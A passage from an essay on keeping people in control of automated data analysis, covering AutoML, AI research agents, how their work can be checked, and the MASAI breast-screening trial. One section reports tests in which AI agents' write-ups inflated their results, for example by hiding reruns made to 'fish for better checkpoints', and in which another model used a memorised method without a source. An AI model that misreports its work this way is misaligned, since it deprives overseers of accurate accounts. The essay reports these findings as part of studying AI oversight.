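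Finally, automation lets people without training in statistics analyse data. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's participants said that experts with doctorates could always do better work than ordinary analysts, but were almost never available: "You can either do good or you can do nothing." Wider access matters for human-centred AI because it gives patients and the public more agency, even though analysts may lose some control. For example, a patients' group with the right data could use such a tool to check whether a hospital's nurses visit poor districts less often, without having to hire an analyst or take the hospital's word.

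Each of these benefits has limits. Timpone and Yang (2025), in *AI, Humans, and Data Science*, recall that easy-to-use statistical software once let survey researchers run analyses they didn't fully understand, and expect AI tools to create similar but larger risks. The patients' group might find a difference between districts that would disappear if it accounted for age. An analyst would probably think of age, but a beginner who trusts the tool might not, and could wrongly accuse the hospital.

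Repeatable results can still be wrong. A tool that always fills blanks with the average will make the same mistake every time, and if a thousand hospitals use its default setting, they will all make it. According to Yuen (2026), in *Advancing Cognitive Pairwise Comparisons for Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, AutoML platforms often give different results and errors on the same problem because each reflects its designers' assumptions. An analyst who uses a tool said to make "no assumptions" is therefore relying on someone else's. Rogers and colleagues add that automated tools can't detect bias in the data they receive, since they have no standard for what an unbiased model would look like.

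The gain for non-experts seems to me the most important consideration on this side, but it depends on the second premise being false. A patients' group gains little agency from a tool if its members can't explain or defend the tool's answer when the hospital disagrees.

### Logs, shared control and settings for each stage

One way to answer the argument is to record the choices as part of the data's provenance, the history of the data and of everything people or software did to them. Rogers and colleagues want this history to include where the data came from, how they changed, how the model was developed, which steps were automatic and why people made particular decisions. With such a log, the doctor could discover that the list of patients is based on medical costs.

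A useful log has to include choices that look trivial. Alizadeh and colleagues give an example from the published study on which the immigration task was based. In one survey, a household income of 999,996 meant that the person hadn't answered. Neither the article nor its supplement explained how the researchers had treated this value. Software that took it literally would record an income of almost a million for everyone who hadn't answered. This omission and three similar ones could change the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000. The researchers' archived computer code resolved all four.

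Reasons are harder to record. Crisan, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Human-Centered Approach for Automating Data Science*, point out that existing tools mostly track what happens inside the automated process and miss the conversations in which colleagues agree on what they want, which influence the result just as much. The only reason an automated search can usually record is that an option scored higher. Its log may also cover 1,200 pipelines, which few doctors would read. Even a doctor who did would still only be approving a finished result, though with better information.

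Mixed-initiative systems try to restore participation by letting both the person and the software take or propose the next step. The idea is older than AutoML. Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, trace it to research on undersea robots, including Sheridan and Verplank's. They reviewed 86 papers on systems for visual data analysis and found no agreed definition of "mixed-initiative". They also found that researchers had explored only a few of the ways people and software could work together.

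The data scientist at the travel company already worked this way with an ordinary AutoML tool. They did a quick automated run to see which variables mattered most, dropped the others, built some new features by hand or collected more data, and ran the tool again. After each run, they could react to the output while the result could still change. Archambault and colleagues think a fully automated analysis lacks this opportunity.

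Yuen proposes a more structured method, where people compare options in pairs. A nurse deciding whom to visit might judge that living alone matters much more than age and slightly more than a recent fall. A formula converts these judgements into weights that the software uses to prepare data, select features or compare models. A colleague can inspect the weights and disagree with one of them. However, Yuen demonstrates the method on film recommendations, where little is at stake, and people can only compare options that someone thought to list.

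The degree of automation can also differ from stage to stage, as Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for automation in general. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland think most stages should run on "cruise control", where the user tells the software which range of options to explore without specifying every step. They would give experts full automation for routine work and quick prototypes. People without technical training would also rely heavily on automation, but with more guidance and safeguards.

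The hospital could let software handle the model's settings and keep three choices for its staff: what a blank reading means, which outcome stands for need, and which error matters more. The software would still have 3⁵ = 243 of the 6,561 analyses to choose from, but the staff would have made the choices that most need their knowledge. They may, however, stop bothering to make them. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland found that many of their participants made little use of charts for following an automated analysis, because good ones took too long to produce.

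Automation can help here by showing which choices matter. The three choices, with three options each, have 27 combinations, and software could produce a list of patients for each combination overnight. If 430 patients appear on all 27 lists, the staff only have to discuss who should get the remaining 70 visits. An analyst working by hand would hardly have time to make 27 lists, so in this case automation gives her a choice she didn't have.

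One existing program for this, *RobustiPy*, runs many versions of a statistical analysis and plots all the results together. For example, if a survey measures one attitude with seven questions, it can try every combination of them, from each question alone to all seven together, which makes 2⁷ − 1 = 127 versions. But it can only vary the choices its user specifies, and it takes the data as given. In one demonstration, its developers reanalysed a psychology study that was retracted after critics suggested that someone had altered the data. Using the published data, the results still appeared to support the study's main hypothesis.

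## AI agents that analyse data and do research: can anyone check the result without redoing it?

Unlike *RobustiPy*, an AI agent can choose which versions of an analysis to try, because it plans the analysis, writes the code, reads the output and decides what to do next. The user may supply only a question and a file. Automation saves no time if checking the agent's answer takes as long as doing the analysis by hand, but if nobody checks it, people rely on choices that no person made or reviewed.

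### From a question to a report

Suppose a doctor at the hospital that sends nurses to 500 patients asks an agent, "Do the visits keep people out of hospital?" A language model turns the question into a plan, such as comparing emergency admissions among visited and unvisited patients. It writes a program and runs it on the hospital's records. If the program crashes, the model reads the error message and fixes the code. It then looks at the results, perhaps adds a comparison by age, and writes a report with charts. The agent has gone through most of the eight stages of data science, while the doctor has only asked the question and received the report.

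*A Composable Agentic System for Automated Visual Data Reporting* (Gyarmati, Moritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind. A user gives the system the address of a dataset, a goal and a desired length. The system cleans the data and works out what the columns mean, searching the web for help with cryptic codes such as "BP", which stood for "Best Paper Award" in a dataset of research articles. An ordinary program calculates summary statistics, and a language model uses them to plan which findings to look for. For each finding, the system writes a database query, repairs it if necessary, and saves the resulting table. A rule-based program chooses the chart, and another model describes the chart in words.

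The system also produces a notebook for each finding, with code that an analyst can run to reproduce it. The notebook and a log of everything the agents did make some mistakes easy to trace. One early report split a chart by a field that had the same value for most of the articles, so the chart showed very little. Someone first had to notice that the finding was weak. An analyst could then follow the log back to a misleading hint from the statistics program and add a rule that it should suggest only fields with enough variety. The rule then applies to all later reports.

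Gyarmati and colleagues warn that even a technically flawless agent may fail if it performs the wrong task. The hospital's agent might correctly report that visited patients had twice as many emergency admissions as the others. The doctor would see at once that this is little evidence of what the visits did, because the hospital chose the patients who most needed them. The records may not show how the hospital made that choice.

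### Where people can step in

*When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (Zhu, 2026) reviewed 60 systems that analyse data with AI and classified each by the most a user can do while the system runs.

| What the user can do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Set the task and receive the result | 10 |
| Ask follow-up questions and redirect the analysis in conversation | 11 |
| Revise plans, intermediate steps or shared work such as code, or compare alternative analyses | 39 |

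By this count, most systems let users participate and not just approve. However, Zhu counted optional modes, so a user can run many of the 39 from start to finish without stepping in. Zhu also selected the systems rather than sampling them, and relied on their documentation without testing them.

Of the 60 systems, Zhu found only seven with a documented way for users to help judge whether the statistics are appropriate. MUSE, for example, warns of questionable treatment of data, such as deleting every record with a missing value, and lets the user choose a repair. ChatDA is instructed to discuss with the user which other causes the analysis should account for. A doctor who can't read code gains little from being able to edit it, but she can answer a question about how the hospital chose its patients.

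Zhu therefore wants agents to ask such questions unprompted. If someone asks whether they sleep longer after walking more, the answer may depend on a few days with hardly any recorded steps. The agent could ask whether those were quiet days or days when the person took their watch off. Asking about everything would cause the same approval fatigue that users of coding agents already suffer from, so an agent has to recognise which answers could change the result. Zhu has built two systems meant to do this but has not tested whether they improve people's analyses.

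The research agent Kosmos, as *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes it, works for up to 12 hours at a time, running 42,000 lines of code on average and analysing 1,500 papers before it reports. Nobody can collaborate with it during the run. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 105 hours to read the code alone. An early mistake can also affect everything after it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* points out that people can review a recommendation before acting on it, while an agent that acts by itself may carry an unsuitable grouping of samples through several later stages.

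In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent chose what to study. It produced five papers without research input from people, and AI reviewers rated their novelty low. During development, the kind of research it did varied with the one or two sentences that set its research area. The researchers' remaining influence over the aim came mostly from those sentences.

### The argument that checking means redoing

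Public services often promise that a person will review what an AI system produces. Relins and Birks (2026), who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that such review makes sense for some tools but is "conceptually incoherent" for many uses of others. They start with narrow tools, such as software that estimates whether two photographs show the same face. Its developers can measure how often it is wrong. An officer can then decide whether a match makes sense without repeating the comparison, by using information the software lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was in prison on the day of the second photograph.

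General-purpose AI, by which Relins and Birks mean systems built on language models, can take over the officer's own analysis. Their argument about it has four steps:

1. The system produces a finished analysis of the kind the officer would otherwise have written, and not a score for her to weigh.
2. To find an error in it, she must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself.
3. If she already knows it, she didn't need the system. If she works it out, she has done the work that the system was supposed to save.
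4. A police force can therefore save time or have meaningful human oversight, but it gets less of one the more it has of the other.

Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve this, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Relins and Birks also cite a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate. They don't think police forces can reserve careful review for important cases, because a supervisor may later use a seemingly routine incident summary to decide whether a child is at risk. They recommend that forces prefer narrow tools where these exist, and stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers can measure how well it does particular police tasks.

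Omissions are hard to catch without redoing the work. Suppose a model condenses 30 reports about a family into two pages and cites a source for each of its 12 statements. An officer can look up the 12 sources in 15 minutes. But if the model left out a neighbour's remark about bruises, no source would lead her to it, and she would have to read all 30 reports to discover the omission.

The second step is too strong for other errors, because people often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The hospital's doctor could reject the comparison of admissions without knowing how much the visits help. The third step also assumes that whoever finds an error has to repeat the analysis herself, but she can tell the agent what is wrong and have it redo the work.

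### Six thousand cells from six people

CellVoyager is an agent that explores measurements of gene activity in single cells, develops hypotheses and tests them. Zhu reports that experts who gave feedback on its work asked for a comparison by donor instead of by cell. The usual way to do this is a pseudobulk analysis. *Differential Expression*, a tutorial for the brisc software, explains that this analysis adds up the counts from each sample's cells of one type, so that each sample contributes a single profile.

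The request matters because cells from the same person resemble each other. Suppose scientists compare three ill people with three healthy ones, and measure a gene's activity in 1,000 cells from each. If the correlation between two cells from the same person is 0.05, then 5 per cent of the variation in the gene's activity is between people and the other 95 per cent is between cells of the same person.

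If a donor contributes m cells, each with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with every other, the variance of the donor's average is:

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance that independent cells would give. Statisticians call the part in brackets the design effect. Here it is:

1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95

The 6,000 cells therefore carry only as much information as 6,000 ÷ 50.95 ≈ 118 independent ones. The standard error, which measures how uncertain an average is, depends on the square root of the variance, so an analysis that treats the cells as independent understates the standard error by a factor of √50.95 ≈ 7.1.

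A common test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5 per cent of the time. When the standard errors are 7.1 times too small, a difference only has to exceed 0.27 true standard errors, which happens by chance about 78 per cent of the time. If 10,000 genes behave like this one and none differs between ill and healthy people, about 7,800 will still test as significant.

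Measuring more cells from each donor adds little information. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cells per donor raises the equivalent number of independent cells only from 118 to 120, while adding six more donors with 1,000 cells each would double it. In the corrected analysis, six donors may well turn out to be too few to show anything.

The code runs without errors, reads the right file and calculates the averages correctly, and anyone who reruns it gets the same numbers. But a specialist can find the mistake in the analysis by asking how many people the cells came from. She doesn't need to know which genes really differ, and the agent can redo the analysis by donor while she does something else. In this case she has participated fully, because her one question changed the result.

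She could do so because the mistake is well known in her field. Zhu hopes that agents will make data analysis accessible to people without statistical training, but these people are the least likely to ask about donors. The AI Act won't prompt them to ask either, since it largely exempts AI built solely for research.

### Automatic checks, reruns and samples

Software can do part of the checking. Zhu notes that explicit tests can catch failed commands and some numerical errors, but that an unsupported generalisation or a misunderstood answer can persist even when the code works. Relins and Birks cite tests on programming tasks that were chosen because success could be measured automatically. Code that passed these tests was often still unfit for use. In *AI Agents and the Future of VIS*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) announced a competition for data-analysis agents in which software grades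 measurable qualities, such as whether the charts are correct, and two or three experts then judge what requires knowledge of the subject.

A well-designed automatic check could catch the donor mistake too. The agent could divide six healthy donors at random into two groups of three. Any systematic difference it finds between the groups is false. A sound method would report about 500 of 10,000 genes as different, and the cell-by-cell method about 7,800. But the check works only if the agent keeps each donor's cells together. If it shuffled individual cells, the faulty method would also report about 500 genes and pass. So whoever designs the check needs the specialist's knowledge, but needs to apply it only once.

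Agents can also repeat the analysis several times independently, so that any disagreement can be investigated. Computing time is usually cheaper than an analyst's. Suppose an agent wrongly treats cells as independent in 30 per cent of its runs. If the mistakes in two runs were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 9 per cent of cases. But two runs of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second run repeats the first one's mistake 80 per cent of the time, both are wrong in 24 per cent of cases, and comparing them won't reveal it. Agreement between reruns is therefore weak evidence unless they use different models or a person does one of them.

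Sampling works well for repeated tasks. Suppose a police force's software writes 2,000 summaries a month, and officers check a random 60 against all the original reports. If 5 per cent of all the summaries had a serious omission, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. So if the officers find none, the force can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, after redoing only 3 per cent of the work. Zhu similarly suggests recording how often research agents make a particular methodological error on a sample of tasks.

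A sample like this contradicts the fourth step of the policing argument, at least for the force as a whole. It helps the family in the 30 reports much less, because nearly 100 of the month's summaries could still have a serious omission and nobody would know which ones. The force would also need a new sample whenever its supplier changed the model, because each sample covers only one version. A scientist who runs a single study can't use this method, because there is no larger set of results to sample from.

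Combining these checks can still take far less time than repeating the whole analysis. If an analysis takes 40 hours by hand, an analyst using an agent might spend eight: one giving instructions, two questioning the assumptions, one comparing reruns and four working out the main result herself. Whether these checks would find the errors that matter depends on the kind of errors agents make, and in 2026 several groups tested this on AI research itself.

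### What agents did with open research questions

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked two agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous reading. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

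Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If such a method averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 20 runs will score about 51.9 on average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which "undercuts the value" of using it.

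However, they had the agents' notes, which someone who reads only the report does not have. Even without the notes, a few fresh runs of the final method would probably have brought the score back to about 50. The exaggerated novelty is harder to check because the reader has to know the earlier literature. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest by adapting the human method, which it had apparently memorised from its training data. It gave no source for the idea.

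In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe problems that rerunning the agents' code would not have exposed. They gave agents the central questions of two finished papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, and more for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented any experiments.

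The original researchers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a handful of ways to detect when a model is given unfamiliar data. When they failed, it concluded that no signal inside the model would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The other based its experiments on a few hand-picked traits. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

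The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same flaws. But the reviews mixed serious criticisms with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An expert could use such a review to decide where to look first, but it is unclear how far she could trust it. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper, though one external tool did recommend accepting early drafts.

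The experts graded the papers in days, whereas the original research had taken months. They could do this partly because they had already spent months on the same question, which is the situation in which Relins and Birks say the system is redundant. Their speed is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that checking means redoing. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They graded only two papers, and companies have since released stronger models.

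Tests of newer models gave broadly similar results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly but were still weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to AI as well as the research.

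Agents can still speed up research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that AI capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Voters and legislators who want to decide how fast this should go therefore have to take much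 of it on trust.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists outside the AI companies, in the United States and Britain, for *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The seven hours presumably exclude time spent checking AI's output, so by their own estimate the scientists still save time after checking, though they may be checking too little.

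### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, checking a result can take people very little work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's article *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and it can check a 10,000-line proof that no person has read.

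Such a proof is a counterexample to the second step of the policing argument, since people can be sure it is valid without knowing it or working it out. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign, but mathematicians have to look for such errors themselves in the roughly 400 manuscripts without checkable proofs.

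People still have to judge whether the computer has proved the right statement. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgets this may write a formal statement that differs from the theorem in the article, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. Finding the difference takes expertise, but a mathematician can do it by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

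Automating the proof from end to end therefore leaves mathematicians a good deal of agency. They can choose the problem, decide what counts as a solution, and verify that they got one. They may lose some understanding, because a proof can pass a computer's check without showing readers why the theorem is true.

No software can check the most important steps of a data analysis the way a proof checker checks a proof. Software can confirm the average of 6,000 measurements, but no rule of logic establishes that three patients are typical of everyone with the disease, or that medical costs are a fair measure of who needs a nurse. People have to interpret the data to decide such things, and competent people may disagree.

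Analysts can still borrow part of the method. They could have the agent list its assumptions separately from the code, as a theorem is stated separately from its proof, and turn some of them into rules that software enforces. One rule might forbid counting more independent observations than there are donors. A specialist who adds that rule corrects every later analysis as well. A reviewer who could never read 42,000 lines of code can read a page of assumptions. But the list may be incomplete, and if nobody at the hospital thought to include how it chose its 500 patients, a reviewer could approve every assumption listed and still wrongly accept the finding that nurses' visits put people in hospital.

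## Shneiderman's proposal and a breast screening trial: high automation with people in control

A specialist who gives an AI agent a rule about counting donors controls every later analysis without doing any of it herself. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks many systems could combine automation and control in this way. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that the two are separate dimensions, so a system can have a high level of both.

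On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting", though he admits he used to repeat the idea in his own textbook. He finds the same mistake in the car industry's levels of self-driving, which run from no automation to full autonomy.

A phone camera shows what he means. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, but the owner sees the picture before she takes it, can touch the face she wants in focus, and can change the brightness afterwards. Most people would have less control over their photographs with a fully manual camera, even though it automates less.

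### Four quadrants

Two dimensions, each low or high, give four combinations. Shneiderman illustrates them with everyday examples and four designs for a device that relieves pain after surgery.

| Human control | Automation | Examples | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip delivers a fixed amount |
| Low | High | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers | A machine chooses the doses, using sensors on the body |
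| High | Low | Cycling, playing the piano, baking | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents overdoses |
| High | High | Lifts, phone cameras | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to her condition, and a control centre monitors hundreds of devices |

Only the patient knows how much pain she feels. The sensors can't measure it, so a machine that chooses every dose by itself lacks the most important information. She can supply it at any time by pressing the trigger, while the software handles things she can't judge, such as how the drug interacts with her illness.

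Shneiderman says designers should "often, but not always" aim for high control and high automation. The exceptions include airbags, which have to open before anyone could approve it, and baking for pleasure, which people don't want a machine to do for them. He also warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that relied on a single sensor. The manual did not describe the software, and the company had not trained pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock could prevent. Many jets have such a lock, which lets the pilot reverse the engines' thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground. A 2026 restatement, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, adds that the right design depends on where a system must act quickly and where people most need to learn.

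### Control over settings, control over judgements

Lifts and cameras are easy cases. A passenger who presses "4" has specified the whole result, and she will notice if the doors open on the wrong floor. The bank's board also controls a setting when it sets its limit at 6 per cent, but the software, not the board, judges whether the fruit picker can repay. The board could fully control its settings and still influence each judgement only through a general rule.

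Controlling each judgement also takes time, and automation usually increases the number of judgements. The loan officer who had time for 48 files a day would have 96 seconds for each if she had to read all 300, and less than ten if there were 3,000. In each case, she may have the same stop button and power to overrule the software. In the extreme case, people have no time to intervene. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless.

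In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) makes a related objection to the whole field of human-centred AI, arguing that it assumes idealised situations and neglects time pressure, high stakes and moral dilemmas. Of the 101 papers she reviewed, 45 discussed explainability, but only about a dozen discussed control, and none discussed agency, control and autonomy together. She also thinks that a system can give each user control at the interface and still change how groups share information and coordinate. For example, a trader can switch off her own algorithm, but not those of other firms that are selling at the same moment. The review suggests that researchers have paid little attention to whether Shneiderman's designs work under pressure, though it doesn't show that they fail.

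Shneiderman concedes part of this, placing airbags and pacemakers in the low-control quadrant because they leave no time for a person to intervene. He says they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. For slower systems, he wants interfaces that show what the software is doing and let people reverse it. He also wants audit trails modelled on aircraft flight recorders, organisations that review their failures and near misses, and independent oversight from regulators, accounting firms and insurers. He points out that managers can often use the logs to repair the damage after trading algorithms cause a market crash. In medicine, there may be time to think about a recommendation or consult a colleague.

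Shneiderman's answer to the objection works well where people can undo a mistake. An exchange can cancel a trade, but a log can't help a woman whose cancer went unnoticed for two years. His answer also moves much of the control from the person handling a case to the people who design and audit the system. They may use it well, but it is a different kind of control.

The two dimensions don't specify who has the control, either. The pain-relief device is such a good example because the patient operates it herself and feels the result. In a bank, a design could score highly on control for the officer and badly for the applicant. There is also no agreed way to measure the score. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy, and until someone develops them, any company can claim that its own product belongs in the best quadrant. His examples do refute the claim that more automation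 must mean less control, but the designers of each system still have to show with evidence whether it leaves people in control.

### Other accounts of control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. It sets two conditions for control, neither of which mentions buttons or settings. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

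Robodebt failed the tracking condition because it demanded as much from the honest fruit picker as from the dishonest one. An airbag can meet both conditions even though nobody operates it, because it responds to a crash and its engineers can answer for how it works. This account therefore explains better than the quadrants why people accept some systems they can't control in the moment. The difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. For example, a credit model might respond perfectly to the bank's reasons but not to the applicant's.

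Sriraam Natarajan and colleagues (2025) distinguish "human in the loop" from "AI in the loop", in which a human expert decides and the AI supports her. As Yuen summarises their argument, designers have to recognise experts as the primary decision-makers to design and evaluate such systems properly. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine switching off the AI. A doctor whom the AI was supporting could carry on more slowly, but the work would stop if she had only been correcting the software's output. This standard is stricter than Shneiderman's because the expert has to make the decisions, not just control the settings. It also offers little guidance for spam filters and other tasks where nobody wants an expert to decide each case.

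Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two co-authors took the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank AI agents by how much the model controls what a program does. The highest-ranked agents can write and run their own code without limits that people have set in advance. They argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control, and that developers should build agents with less autonomy that people can still oversee.

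This position is closer to Shneiderman's than its seeming return to a single scale suggests. By definition, people have little control over an agent if they set no limits on it, and Shneiderman would call such an agent excessively automated. The two positions differ more on agents with slightly less autonomy. Shneiderman expects good design to let automation and control rise together, while Mitchell and her co-authors expect each increase in autonomy to bring more risk. An agent that can do anything in a sealed test environment but nothing outside it fits Shneiderman's view better, provided that the environment stays sealed.

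### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A medical trial can test these ideas better than lifts can, because radiologists make difficult judgements and the people they screen bear the consequences. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and the second can see what the first concluded. Double reading finds some cancers that one reader would miss, but many countries have too few breast radiologists, and the great majority of women screened don't have cancer.

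The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used AI to choose which examinations needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. After staff had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to standard double reading or to the AI group. In the AI group:

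1. Software called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two read it if the score was 10.
3. If the score was 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them.
4. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

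Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part in the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her last screening.

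| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was almost the same.

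The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

- With AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5 per cent
- Without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8 per cent

The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI procedure was not much worse, which they defined as at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The procedure therefore met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also describes the reduction as non-significant, but says the trial confirms that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening.

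The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity counts every cancer found as a success. Some in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, would never have harmed the woman, and finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group. Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry but doesn't rule it out.

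All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial also tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks and how much from knowing the risk score.

### What the radiologists still decided

Radiologists read every mammogram in the AI group and decided whether to call each woman back, so the AI was in the radiologists' loop by the standard of Natarajan and colleagues. Transpara also couldn't determine its own next steps, so the case against fully autonomous agents doesn't apply to it.

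The software did fully automate one decision, which was who would get a second reader. In the safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, 92 per cent of the examinations in the AI group had scores of 1 to 9, and each went to a single radiologist. The radiologist could still refer a case to a meeting, but nobody checked each score before it determined how many readers there would be.

The software was also meant to influence how radiologists judged the images. Radiologists saw the risk score while reading, and Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", expecting fewer false alarms when the score was low and fewer missed cancers when it was high. The EU's AI Act treats such influence as a danger that overseers should remain aware of. It did no visible harm in this trial, since the false-positive rate in the safety analysis was 1.5 per cent in both groups. But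 Lång and colleagues warn that doctors may come to rely on AI too much once studies have found it safe.

The radiologists used their own judgement rather than simply approving the software's suggestions. In the safety analysis, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and decided against recall in the other 301 cases (61 per cent). Follow-up had not finished, so the safety analysis can't show how often they were right.

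The radiologists also had time to look at the images. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that rate, a radiologist looks at the images for sixty times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim.

MASAI therefore supports a modest form of Shneiderman's proposal. The trial had high automation for sorting examinations but much less for interpreting them, so it doesn't show that screening would work without radiologists. In the safety analysis, radiologists found cancer in six of the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. Letting the software clear all these women by itself, which would be the next step in automation, would have saved radiologists about 610 hours, roughly two thirds of the reading that remained in the AI group. Screening might then have missed up to six of the group's 244 cancers. It could have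 missed fewer, because staff could still refer women who reported a lump to a radiologist.

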